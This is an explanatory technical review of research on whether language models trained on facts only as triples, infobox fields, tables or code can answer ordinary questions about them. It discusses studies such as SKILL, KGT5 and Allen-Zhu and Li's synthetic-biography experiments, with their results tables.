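# Recall in prose of facts a language model has seen only as triples, tables or code

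## Structured records, and what counts as recall in prose

Large language models learn facts from their training text. Much of that text is ordinary prose, but some of it holds facts as structured records, which have a fixed machine-readable form, such as a table row, a field in a Wikipedia infobox, a database entry or a value in a computer program. Wikidata, the public database that supplies some of Wikipedia's infobox data, held about 16 billion three-part records in 2025. If a fact occurs in the training data only as a record, can the model later give it in answer to an ordinary question? The answer matters to developers who try to keep a model ignorant of a subject by removing that subject from the training data. Text-only filtering, which works on prose and either doesn't examine structured records or recognizes them poorly, may remove articles about the subject but leave spreadsheets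 about it.

### One fact, five records

Suppose a person named Maren Tolvik was born in a town called Osterhalm, both invented for this example. A training corpus could give her birthplace in any of the first five forms below. The last line shows how a user would ask for it.

```
Triple with names     (Maren Tolvik, place of birth, Osterhalm)
Wikidata-style        (Q900417203, P19, Q900652118)
Infobox field         | birth_place = Osterhalm
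CSV row               Maren Tolvik,1961,Osterhalm,hydrologist
Python dictionary     "Maren Tolvik": {"born_in": "Osterhalm"},

Question              Where was Maren Tolvik born?
```

A triple is a fact written as subject, relation, object. *Combining pre-trained language models and structured knowledge* (Colon-Hernandez, Havasi and colleagues, 2021) defines a knowledge graph as a set of such triples, with subjects and objects as nodes and relations as labelled edges between them. A language model usually receives the words of a triple in a row, perhaps with separators, rather than the graph itself. Colon-Hernandez and colleagues suspected that this format has a drawback, because "cat located at housing" loses some of the syntax of "a cat is located at a house", but they did not test this. Even so, a triple that uses names is about as close to a sentence as a structured record comes. It lacks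 a verb and a tense, but its subject, relation and object appear side by side in English words.

The Wikidata-style statement contains no English. P19 is Wikidata's real identifier for place of birth, but the two Q numbers are made up. The names for all three identifiers are in other records. To answer the question from this line, a model would need to have learned what each identifier means and then combine those three facts.

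The infobox field has a readable relation and a value but no subject; Tolvik's name is several lines up, or only in the page title. The CSV row (comma-separated values, a plain-text table) has no relation. The word "birthplace" appears only in the header, which may be thousands of rows away, so only the position of "Osterhalm" in the row shows that Tolvik was born there rather than works there. The Python entry keeps all three parts together, much as the triple does, inside quotation marks and braces. But the programmer chose the label `born_in`, and could as easily have typed `loc1`.

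Verbalization turns a structured record into an ordinary sentence, here "Maren Tolvik was born in Osterhalm." This takes more than joining the parts together. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025), a technical report, gives the example of the Wikidata triple [Habinnas, occupation, craftsman], which becomes "Habinnas is an occupation craftsman" when its parts are simply joined. Readers of experiments on "structured knowledge" should check for verbalization, because a model trained on verbalized triples is trained on sentences.

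### Memorized facts and extractable facts

Training text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. For the named triple, this raises the probability of "Osterhalm" after "(Maren Tolvik, place of birth,". Each occurrence of the fact in training, including repeats, is one exposure, and each exposure pushes this probability up. Training on the triple does not directly raise the probability of "Osterhalm" after "Where was Maren Tolvik born?" If that probability also rises, it is because the model processes the record and the question in partly the same way.

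A fact is memorized if the model can reproduce it when given the training text that preceded it, and extractable if the model can give it in answer to questions whose wording was not in the training text for that fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) point out that a model might complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with "Hodgenville" but fail to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" Their experiments produced models that had memorized facts they could not extract.

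Other researchers use these words differently. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) call roughly the same contrast verbatim and factual memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Ho, Lemley and Liang (2026) use "extractable memorization" for generating the training text itself, which is closer to what "memorized" means above. Their main point still applies here. A model's output is evidence of memory only by comparison with similar text that it never trained on. On Wikipedia, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings from outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from inside it, because some text is predictable. Similarly, if half the people in the data come from Osterhalm, a model can guess a person's birthplace correctly without having memorized it.

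A fact's request form is the wording or layout used to ask for it, a term from Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. Request forms include a statement to complete, a question and a list entry. Prose recall means correctly answering a natural-language question from the model's weights alone. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named the corresponding test closed-book question answering, after exams taken without a textbook. They fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, on questions and answers, then asked it other questions without supplying any documents.

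Exact match, the usual rule for scoring such a test, accepts only listed answers, so it can mark correct answers wrong. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that the rule had marked wrong, they found that only 62% were really wrong. Some of the others differed only in phrasing ("April 15" for "April 15th"), some were correct but missing from the list, and some were responses to questions with no definite answer. Invented facts mostly avoid these problems, since the experimenter decides that Tolvik has one birthplace with one spelling.

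A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but fail to retrieve it when asked. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that BART had difficulty with both storage and retrieval. A good experiment therefore also tests whether the model can complete the original record. If it completes the record with "Osterhalm" but answers the question differently, the fact is memorized but this question does not extract it.

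There remains the problem that a model may do badly merely because it has never learned to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li dealt with this by splitting their facts. They invented 100,000 people, trained models on a biography of every one of them, supplied questions and answers for only half, and took their score from the other half. The birthplaces of that other half are held-out facts: the model trained on them but never saw a question and answer about them. (In much of machine learning "held-out" means absent from training altogether, so the term needs some care.)

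### Facts that also occur in prose

A commercial chatbot will very likely answer "the Palme d'Or" if asked what top prize *Pulp Fiction* won at Cannes. Wikidata can store that fact as the triple (Pulp Fiction, award received, Palme d'Or), but film critics have also written it in sentences many times, so the correct answer is no evidence that the model learned anything from the triple. The same is true of most real facts, because facts in a database have usually been written in sentences too.

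Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, and a search would not be conclusive anyway. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that removing a question from a corpus may leave behind a paraphrase, a French version or an ungrammatical one. Open corpora help. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, worked with nanochat, a family of small models whose whole pretraining corpus is public. For each question they retrieved up to 100 candidate documents, searched them for the answer string, and had a language model judge whether the passage containing it answered the question. Of 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, 66.2% had a passage that did. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters answered about 20% of those items correctly without being given any documents, compared with 0.8% of the rest.

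That large gap is good evidence that the answers come from the corpus. But Gu and colleagues sorted questions by whether a document contains the answer, not by whether the answer appears in a paragraph or a table, so a model's entire 20% could come from paragraphs.

### The clean test

To make sure a model has seen facts only as records, researchers can invent the facts, show them to the model in that form, and ask about them in sentences. As a control, they show other copies of the same model the same facts in prose, the same number of times.

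Invented facts are less likely than altered ones to conflict with what a model has already learned. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an older test set that places the United Kingdom in Oceania, which contradicts what the model has stored about, say, European football. In that set, 38% of the subjects appear with their original, true objects in at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles. After fine-tuning on altered versions of such common facts, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts. Such failures could come from the conflict rather than from the form of the training data. Zheng and colleagues instead built fictional future events from triples such as (Typhoon Kael, wind speed, 130 knots), and only 0.39% of their subject–object pairs are that common on Wikipedia. However,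 they converted the triples into news articles and questions before training, so their results concern learning from prose.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o write documents about fictional events and added further safeguards. For their multiple-choice tests, they kept only the questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the document. They also trained a control model on ordinary web text alone, and it did not improve on questions about the fictional events. Their material includes "fictsheets", which are close to structured records and outline the people, places and other details of each event. Training on fictsheets improved multiple-choice accuracy less than training on any of the document sets, even though the model had memorized most of the fictsheets.

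The fictsheets differed from the other documents in more than their structure, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of structured data. They were less varied, and there were only 100 of them, about two-thirds in the training set. Because fiction always made up 5% of each training batch, the model cycled through the fictsheets far more often than through the larger sets of documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that accuracy rose on questions about events they had left out of training, almost as much as on questions about events they had included, so some of the gain evidently came from the general character of the fiction.

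A clean test therefore needs questions about people whose records the model never saw, to measure such leakage. It also needs a guessing baseline. Many employers in Allen-Zhu and Li's data have their headquarters in New York, so a model that always answers "New York" scores fairly well on questions about where people work.

The format of the control group's prose also matters. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) varied the training and test formats separately in about 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. Question-and-answer pairs were among the most effective training formats, and Wikipedia-style articles were among the least. In one preliminary experiment, a model fine-tuned on 259 Wikipedia articles about events of 2024 answered only 11% of the questions correctly. If a group trained on records had also scored 11%, there would be little reason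 to blame the records. In *SKILL* (2022), T5 models trained on triples performed competitively with models trained on sentences holding the same knowledge. This is the right comparison, although it used real facts from public knowledge graphs rather than invented ones.

### What the model learns from other facts

The clean test has three versions, which differ in the help the model gets from facts other than the one in question.

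In the version with no paired examples, everyone's birthplace appears only as a record, so the training data never connect "place of birth" in a triple with "born" in a question. This condition is hard to meet strictly. A model pretrained on Wikipedia has already seen many pages whose infobox repeats facts from the opening sentence. Training it on invented records afterwards adds new facts but doesn't undo its exposure to those pairs. Only training from scratch on text chosen to exclude such pairs meets the condition.

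A model can learn how records correspond to prose from paired examples, which are facts that appear in the training data both as records and as sentences or questions. Suppose the corpus contains both the triple (Pavel Dorrin, place of birth, Lundwick) and the sentence "Pavel Dorrin was born in Lundwick", and similar pairs for a thousand other people, but Tolvik appears only in a triple. The test is whether the model applies what it could learn from those pairs to state the fact about Tolvik in prose.

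Jang and colleagues show how much such help can matter. They first trained one model on invented countries and their capitals as plain statements, and another on the same facts in five forms, including questions and lines such as "Capital of A: B". They then trained both models identically on 1,000 new capitals, all as statements. Both models completed the new statements almost perfectly (0.995 and 0.997). Given the list entry "- Capital of X:", a form neither had trained on, the statement-only model scored 0.000 and the five-form model 0.977. The new facts were trained as sentences and tested in a form closer to a record, which is the reverse of the direction that matters for Tolvik. Still, both models had the same training on the new facts, so only their experience with other facts can account for the difference.

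In the remaining version, the model first trains on the records alone and is later fine-tuned on questions and answers about Dorrin and others, but never about Tolvik. Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot in a similar way. For facts in sentences, Allen-Zhu and Li found that this order worked much worse than putting the same questions into the original training data, even though the model sees the same material either way. With one biography per person, models answered 86.6% of held-out questions when the other people's questions were part of the original training, and 9.7% when those questions came only in later fine-tuning.

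## Training on knowledge-base triples and testing with questions

*SKILL* followed this last order, with triples in place of biographies. Fedor Moiseev and colleagues took T5 models pretrained on web text, trained them further on 35.7 million Wikidata triples, and then fine-tuned them on ordinary questions and answers. They trained other copies on the same knowledge written as sentences, and a third group only on more web text.

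### Matching triples with sentences

The sentences came from KELM, a corpus that another group had made by fine-tuning a T5 model to turn Wikidata triples into sentences. KELM has 15.6 million sentences for the 35.7 million triples, because one sentence often covers several. For example, "Quentin Tarantino won the Palme d'Or in 1994 for Pulp Fiction" gives the award, its winner and its year. Moiseev and colleagues took their triples from the same snapshot of Wikidata, so the two corpora held the same facts, apart from any that the T5 model dropped or garbled.

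T5 learns by filling in blanks. In each triple, the researchers blanked out either the subject or the object, so the model might have to supply "Palme d'Or" after "Pulp Fiction, award received". In KELM sentences, they searched for the same subject or object and blanked it out. They never blanked out the relation because they had no reliable way to find it in a sentence, since "cast member" can become "starred in", "was an actor in" or "played Vincent Vega in". Whether the models trained on triples or KELM sentences, half of their training material was C4, T5's original web training text, to keep them from getting worse at ordinary English. The models trained without triples or KELM sentences were trained on the same amount of C4 and nothing else.

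They did this with models of about 250 million, 800 million and 11 billion parameters (base, large and XXL), and tested each on four question sets. The makers of FreebaseQA had matched trivia questions with triples from Freebase, an older database that Wikidata has mostly absorbed. The makers of WikiHop had generated its questions from Wikidata triples. TriviaQA and Natural Questions have no such connection, so Moiseev and colleagues also scored a "matched" subset of each, keeping a question only if some triple joins its answer to something that the question names. The exact-match scores for XXL on the test questions were:

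| Question set | Original XXL | + web text only | + triples | + KELM sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 45.02 | 44.14 | 47.25 | 45.90 |
| WikiHop | 24.80 | 22.23 | 27.65 | 26.26 |
| TriviaQA, matched | 53.10 | 52.19 | 54.18 | 54.21 |
| TriviaQA, all | 42.21 | 40.99 | 43.54 | 42.95 |
| Natural Questions, matched | 43.72 | 40.26 | 44.37 | 44.16 |
| Natural Questions, all | 32.27 | 31.08 | 32.74 | 32.60 |

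Models trained on triples did about as well as those trained on sentences. Triples were 1.4 points ahead on both FreebaseQA and WikiHop, but their lead on the matched Natural Questions was only one question out of 462. In the smaller models, which form scored higher varied by question set. With one score per model and no error bars, these results don't justify ranking either form above the other. Triples helped most on WikiHop, but its questions were made from Wikidata triples, so their wording may slightly favour that form.

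A tie can mean that both forms helped or that neither helped much, and here the gains were small. Compared with the original XXL, training on triples added 2.2 points on FreebaseQA, 2.9 on WikiHop and 1.1 on the matched TriviaQA. On the matched Natural Questions it added three correct answers. The gains are larger when compared with the XXL trained on more web text, but only because that extra training made XXL worse, perhaps because it had already been trained on C4.

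The choice of baseline also affects the claim in *SKILL* that larger models benefit more. Against the web-text group, the gain on FreebaseQA grows from 0.05 points in the base model to 1.3 in the large one and 3.1 in XXL. Against the original models, the gains are 0.8, 2.4 and 2.2. On WikiHop, the gain still grows somewhat with model size against either baseline (1.8, 2.3 and 2.9 against the original models), so the claim may still be right. But most of the apparent trend comes from XXL getting worse after training on web text.

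Fine-tuning could also hide a difference between the groups. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) found that between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions it checked in popular datasets, including Natural Questions, were rewordings of training questions. A model can answer those from fine-tuning alone, whatever it was trained on earlier.

### Too few passes to memorize Wikidata

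Both groups of models saw the same number of examples, but KELM has fewer, so the base and large models went through its sentences 16.38 times and the triples 7.17 times. The average number of blanks per fact, over 35.7 million facts, was still about the same in both groups. T5 trains only on what it has to fill in, and each showing of a sentence blanked out the subject or object of just one triple, even if the sentence contained three. Facts in sentences did appear more often as context, which may have given the sentences an advantage and would make it more impressive that the triples matched them, but it is hard to know how much that context is worth.

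Moiseev and colleagues trained XXL for only a fifth as many steps. If they kept the same batch size, that comes to about 1.4 passes over the triples and 3.3 over the sentences.

*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024) measured how many training passes a model needs to learn facts that appear in only one wording. The researchers trained models from scratch on Google's Knowledge Graph. The models were decoder-only, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it, and had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The training data contained no sentences, only triples with a marker before each part, and each triple occurred once per pass. To test a model, the researchers gave it a subject and a relation and counted its answer as an error if no training triple combined them with that object.

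Getting close to the lowest error rate took at least 20 passes over the training data. Even then, on a set of about 6.5 million triples, the largest and longest-trained model still got about 5% of its own training facts wrong. Always choosing the most probable token cut this to about 1.5%, but omitted some correct answers where a relation has several, such as a paper's authors. Adding more triples made a model of a given size less accurate, whereas adding more text usually makes it more accurate. Hron and colleagues attribute this to the lack of repetition and to one triple rarely helping to predict another. For example, knowing the tracks on one album doesn't reveal the tracks on the next.

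These models could not have understood a question, so the experiment tested only whether they memorized facts, not whether those facts could be extracted. It still suggests why training on 35.7 million triples improved XXL so little. After 1.4 passes over the triples, XXL had probably memorized few facts that it didn't already know, though a pretrained model with 11 billion parameters may need fewer exposures than Hron and colleagues' models did. *SKILL* does not report testing whether its models could complete the triples, so the gains could be small because the models memorized few of the facts or because they had trouble retrieving them.

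### A graph small enough to memorize

Moiseev and colleagues also tried a much smaller graph, with very different results. WikiMovies has 134,741 triples about films, and they trained the large model on it for about 380 passes, again mixed half and half with C4. They then fine-tuned and tested it on MetaQA, a set of questions about the same films. A one-step question, such as "What films does Paresh Rawal appear in?", needs one kind of triple. A two-step question, such as one asking who directed the films that Laura Kerr wrote, requires joining triples together, and a three-step question needs a longer chain. The exact-match scores were:

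| MetaQA test questions | Original large model | + web text only | + film triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 24.5 | 23.5 | 71.5 |
| Two steps | 32.7 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Three steps | 42.3 | 39.7 | 43.4 |

The increase from 24.5 to 71.5 is the strongest evidence in *SKILL* that a model can use what it learned from triples to answer questions in prose. It isn't evidence that triples work as well as sentences, because no model in this part of the experiment trained on sentences about the same films.

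The original model scored higher the more steps a question had, probably because the answers to longer questions are easier to guess. *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2017), which introduced MetaQA, lists how many questions it has of each type. By those counts, about 38% of the two-step questions and 57% of the three-step ones ask for a genre, a language or a release year. A model that answers "English" when asked for a language, or "Drama" when asked for a genre, will get some of these right without knowing anything about the film. So a score of 43.4 on three-step questions is not evidence of reasoning, and training on the triples added only about a point to it. The model had apparently learned many separate facts without learning to join them. Moiseev and colleagues suspected that training on one triple at a time teaches a model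 too little about how the triples connect.

### Did the test facts leak into the questions?

Before testing, the model had trained on 96,106 one-step questions with their answers. If these contained the facts being tested, less of the model's test performance would be due to the triples.

The questions come from *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016), which also introduced WikiMovies. Miller and colleagues turned questions that people had written into patterns such as "What movies did [actor] star in?" and filled the patterns with names from the graph. No question appears in both the training and the test set, even in different words, but the same fact can be the basis for questions in both. For example, the triple (Blade Runner, directed by, Ridley Scott) answers both "Who directed Blade Runner?" and "What did Ridley Scott direct?",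 and one of these could be in the training set and the other in the test set.

Zhang and colleagues paired the name in each question with its answer and found that only 34.5% of the pairs in the one-step test were new. The rest had already occurred in training questions, so most of the test did not use held-out facts. The researchers warned that a model could answer many of the questions by memorizing pairs.

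The overlap alone can't explain the whole jump, because the original T5 model trained on the same questions and scored only 24.5. But T5 may have made poor use of them. Miller and colleagues tested a simple model that learned to match questions with answers, without access to the graph or any document, and its first choice was correct for 54.4% of the test questions. Its task was easier, because it chose from a list of names while T5 had to write out the answer. Still, the training questions evidently contain a lot of information about the test, and training on the film triples could have helped T5 use it, if only by making the names familiar.

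In the worst case for the triples, the model would have learned to answer every question about a repeated pair. If pairs and questions overlap to the same extent, that would give it about 65.5 points, and it would need to answer only a sixth of the questions about new pairs to reach 71.5, which it might do by guessing. This seems unlikely, given how little the original T5 model gained from the same repetition. A separate score for the new pairs would settle the matter, but *SKILL* doesn't give one.

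The training questions also gave T5 many examples of questions whose answers the graph held as triples. *ReasoningLM* (2024) selected one training question for each pattern in one-step MetaQA and ended up with 161, so each pattern occurs about 600 times on average in the training questions. By the time of the test, T5 had seen each kind of question answered many times about other films. Fine-tuning a chatbot on general questions gives it far less direct help with the records in its training data.

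Miller and colleagues kept a triple only if its subject and object also appeared in their collection of Wikipedia articles, because they wanted every question to be answerable from prose too. T5 had trained on a large sample of the web, so it may well have read about many of the same films in prose. It may have learned new facts from the triples, or the triples may have made partly learned facts easier to retrieve. The difference is important for text-only filtering, because removing the prose may be enough if a record can only strengthen what a model has already learned from prose.

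### A model that had read no prose

In *Sequence-to-Sequence Knowledge Graph Completion and Question Answering*, Saxena, Kochsiek and Gemulla (2022) ruled out earlier training on text by starting their model, KGT5, from random weights. KGT5 has the same design as the smallest T5 model (60 million parameters). They first trained it to complete triples in both directions. For example, given "predict tail: barack obama | born in", it had to produce "united states". They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers, with triples making up half of each batch. The only English in its training data was in the names, the relation labels and the questions.

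KGT5's first answer was correct for 56.1% of the questions in WebQuestionsSP, a set that Freebase can answer. A T5 model of the same size, pretrained on web text and given the same kind of fine-tuning on questions, scored 31.3%. A model evidently doesn't need pretraining on ordinary prose to answer questions with the help of triples, as long as it has been fine-tuned on other questions. Saxena and colleagues note that the comparison was a little unfair, because the triples were chosen to suit the questions but the web text wasn't.

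KGT5 reached 56.1% mostly by making good guesses from patterns in the graph and the questions, rather than by recalling particular triples. Another version was trained on only a randomly chosen half of the graph. An exact database search of that half answered 56.9% of the questions, so about 43% needed a fact that had been deleted, yet this version still scored 50.5%. Restoring the missing triples raised the score by only 5.6 points, and part of that gain may come from the scoring method, which favoured answers close to the question's subject in the graph.

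A test on 21 million Wikidata triples gave a similar result. Saxena and colleagues scored how highly each model ranked the right answer, where 1 means the right answer always came first. KGT5 scored 0.304 on triples from its training data and 0.300 on triples it had never seen. A conventional graph model with ten times as many parameters scored 0.721 on the training triples and 0.308 on the unseen ones. Saxena and colleagues concluded that KGT5 is "rather poor at memorizing facts" and suggested that it may be too small.

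With half of MetaQA's film triples deleted, a database search answered 67.7% of the one-step questions. KGT5 answered 73.1% without using the graph at test time. It must have got some of those answers without recalling a triple, either by inference, by guessing or from the training questions, where many of the test pairs also occur.

### Asking before any practice with questions

All of these question scores came after fine-tuning on questions. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, Heinzerling and Inui (2020) tested a model both before and after such fine-tuning, although they trained it on triples written as sentences. They turned 100,000 Wikidata records into sentences of the form "S was born in O", where S is a person and O a place, and added 100,000 of the form "S died in O" so that the model could not succeed by linking each person with a single place. They then trained RoBERTa, a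 language model already pretrained on a large amount of prose, on all 200,000 sentences until it could fill in 98% of the places.

The model had memorized nearly all of these birthplaces, but its accuracy fell when the wording changed. Accuracy was 95% with an ellipsis added to the original sentence, 32% with a plain question, and 20% with "S is from O". With some wordings it was as low as 3%.

Heinzerling and Inui fixed most of this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on a few of the facts in the new wording. They then tested it on all 100,000 facts. Wordings close to the original needed only 5 to 50 examples for good results, and more distant ones needed up to 500 to reach 90%. At least 99.5% of the tested facts had therefore not appeared in the new wording during fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li had far less success when they added questions after training. Their models had been trained only on invented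 biographies, each with several facts about a person, whereas RoBERTa had been pretrained on ordinary English and each of its new sentences contained just one name and one place. Either difference could explain the contrast.

Pretraining on English helped the model recall facts from reworded sentences. When Heinzerling and Inui repeated the experiment with a randomly initialized copy of RoBERTa, it did much worse on these sentences, and on the most distant wordings it scored only 1% to 4% even after 500 examples. But in their capacity tests, which used up to 10 million statements, randomly initialized models memorized better than pretrained ones.

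They also found that accuracy tended to fall as the distance between the model's internal representations of two wordings grew (a correlation of −0.68). The triple "(Maren Tolvik, place of birth, Osterhalm)" is presumably further from a question than the sentence "Maren Tolvik was born in Osterhalm" is. If so, a model trained on raw triples should score below 32% before any practice with questions. This prediction extrapolates from results on sentences, and these experiments didn't test it.

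### The missing comparison

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares triples with sentences as training data for decoder-only models, and none that isolates facts seen only as records. A related paper, *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025), studies how much knowledge to add during pretraining. It tests models on Wikidata triples by turning each one into a question and checking which of several answers the model gives the highest probability. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, and the score does not show whether the model learned a fact from a record or a paragraph.

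The absence of decoder-only models matters because they learn a triple in only one direction. *SKILL* blanked out subjects as well as objects, and Saxena and colleagues trained KGT5 both ways, so their models learned to predict a film from its director as well as a director from a film. A decoder-only model trained on Tolvik's triple learns only to predict Osterhalm from her name. Even if it learned to say where Tolvik was born, the film results would be a poor guide to whether it could name someone born in Osterhalm.

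## How repetition and rewording make a stored fact extractable

Each triple in *SKILL* had one fixed wording, so longer training could only repeat it. Allen-Zhu and Li used their 100,000 invented people to test whether repetition is enough for decoder-only models. They varied how many versions of each biography a model saw but kept the total amount of training the same.

### One biography, 540 times

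Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. The researchers drew the first five independently at random and set the city of work to the employer's headquarters. They wrote one sentence for each attribute, choosing from about 50 templates. One biography begins with "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". The rest refers to her as "she" and describes her childhood in Princeton, studies at MIT, degree in communications and job at Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

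In the basic dataset, each person had one biography, with the sentences in this order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from random weights, with about 540 passes through the dataset. By then it predicted the tokens of the attributes with more than 99% accuracy, so it had memorized them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"

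Full fine-tuning taught the model nearly all the answers about the first half. On the held-out half, it failed with every fine-tuning method tried, and scored 9.7% with the settings adopted. More than half of that score came from birth dates, which it got right 33% of the time. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, also failed, even with more repetition (1,350 passes over the biographies).

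The other datasets gave each person more varied text. The number of training steps stayed the same, so a model with five biographies per person saw each biography about 108 times, instead of seeing a single biography 540 times.

| Text about each person | Held-out questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography, same sentence order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentence order differs between people | 4.4% |
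| Five wordings, same sentence order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies, both reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Shuffling the same six sentences helped more than rewording them. But a single shuffled biography was worse than the basic version, probably because the birth date no longer always came straight after the name. Using the full name in every sentence instead of "she" or "he" also helped. Translating biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40% in a trial that Allen-Zhu and Li mention without giving details.

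### What the model attaches a value to

When a decoder-only model reaches "Meta Platforms" in the fixed biography, it has already processed Forger's name, birth date, birth city, university and field of study. The birth date and city alone identify almost everyone in the dataset, because they have over 13 million possible combinations and there are only 100,000 people. The model can therefore predict the employer from these attributes without ever connecting it to the name, but a question about Forger's employer contains only her name.

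Allen-Zhu and Li checked whether this had happened by probing, which means training a simple classifier to predict something from a model's internal activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information. The researchers froze the trained model, apart from a small adjustment to its input embeddings, and gave it the biographies again. They took its last-layer activations at six points, each just before one of the attributes. At every point, they trained linear classifiers to predict all the attributes, including those that came later in the biography.

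In the basic dataset, the classifier identified the first token of the employer's name 1.2% of the time just before the birth city, 1.3% before the university and 2.4% before the field of study. Always guessing the most common token would have scored 1.5%. Just before the employer, accuracy was 99.5%. The model could infer almost nothing about the employer from the person's name alone, and needed the attributes that came between the two.

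With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers scored at least 99.8% on every attribute from the first point, where the model had read the name but no attributes. Shuffling has this effect because it makes the other attributes unreliable clues. In five random orders, a given attribute comes straight after the name at least once for about 60% of people, and in those biographies the model has to predict it from the name alone.

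Rewording without shuffling had a partial effect. With five wordings that kept the attributes in the same order, the classifier identified the field of study 42% of the time at the point just before the birth date, 60% before the birth city, 76% before the university and 99.5% before the field of study. The model could get the answer from the name for some people, but for others it still needed the earlier attributes.

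In another dataset, Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the sentences in pairs, so that the university, for example, always came somewhere before the field of study. The classifier predicted the field of study much better once the university had appeared, even though each person had two differently worded biographies. Evidently the model keeps using a clue as long as it remains in the training text.

These classifiers depend partly on the wording around each point, so the researchers trained others on activations from an input that contained only a person's name. The accuracy of the name-only classifiers correlated closely with how well each model answered held-out questions after fine-tuning. Both measures also rose together when the researchers deliberately changed the training text, which makes their explanation convincing, although the correlation alone wouldn't prove much.

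Models that fill in blanks, such as T5 and RoBERTa, can use the text on both sides of a blank, so sentence order matters less to them. But they can still learn to predict a value from neighboring words instead of from the person it describes. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model of this type by hiding individual words, and it could predict "Bellevue" from the "WA" next to it rather than from the person's name. The model did well on birth dates, whose parts don't predict each other, and on fields of study, which are often single words, but it did badly on the other attributes, even with varied biographies. *SKILL* avoided this problem by blanking out the whole object of a triple, so no part of the value was left as a clue.

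### Exposures and storage

In a 2024 instalment of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many bits of knowledge models store, separately from how much they can extract. A birth city chosen at random from 200 contains about 7.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 200), and one person's attributes together contain about 48. They estimated how many of these bits a model had stored by subtracting its remaining uncertainty, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the correct values. They did the same for names and added up the results for everyone in the dataset.

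Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100. At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters could store the attributes of nearly four million people after 1,000 exposures, and about half as many after 100.

In that experiment the researchers reworded and reshuffled each biography at every exposure. They also trained models on one fixed biography per person, repeated 1,000 times, and these models stored almost as much. But training on essentially this fixed dataset had led to a score of 4.4% on held-out questions. Allen-Zhu and Li describe its facts as nearly 0% extractable, based on their earlier experiments rather than a new test.

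They did run a new extraction test on the varied biographies, again fine-tuning on half of the people. The models could answer questions about nearly everything they had memorized. Only models filled to capacity did noticeably worse, by a factor of about 1.2. So repetition largely determines how much a model stores, whatever the wording, but without variation the model may be unable to use what it has stored. Models trained on fixed biographies also stored slightly less than those trained on varied ones, apparently because they used some capacity to memorize the sentences themselves.

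A model stores much less from 100 exposures to a fact when the rest of the training text is full of rare facts. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the text came from biographies of 100 million other people, too many for the model to see any of them often. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored about a twentieth as much useful information as it did without this filler. With 1,000 exposures, storage fell by a factor of 1.3. When the filler instead repeated biographies of only 1,000 people, storage did not fall.

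The web contains many facts that occur only once or twice, so a model may store a record with 100 copies in a web corpus much less well than the clean experiments suggest. However, Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one by putting a special token before every useful biography, which they compare to starting each Wikipedia paragraph with "wikipedia.org". The fixed layout of an infobox or a database file might have a similar effect, but they didn't test that.

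### Help from facts about other people

A model can also learn to answer questions about a person from a single fixed biography if its original training data includes questions about other people. Models trained this way scored 86.6%. Allen-Zhu and Li call this mixed training, and they studied how it works by testing the model repeatedly as it trained.

The model first learned the answers to the training questions. A question contains a name but none of the person's other attributes, so the model had to attach each answer to the name. It then got better at predicting the same people's biographies. It caught up on everyone else's biographies later, and its accuracy on held-out questions rose last. It seems to have learned from the first group to store attributes under names, and then to have done the same for people it had never seen questions about.

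Questions made up four-fifths of the text in this mixed training, and accuracy was lower with smaller shares, especially when the biographies were not varied. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li note that the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange supplied only 2% of the training text for Llama, Meta's language model. When they used more natural biographies written by Llama, accuracy after mixed training was also somewhat lower, at 77.7%.

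Training a model on two forms of the same facts can also do harm. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, studied cases where a model stores the same content separately for each form. When they trained a small model on biographies and questions about the same facts, the two forms competed for the model's capacity. The model did worse than one that used separate vocabularies for the two forms and so could hardly share anything between them.

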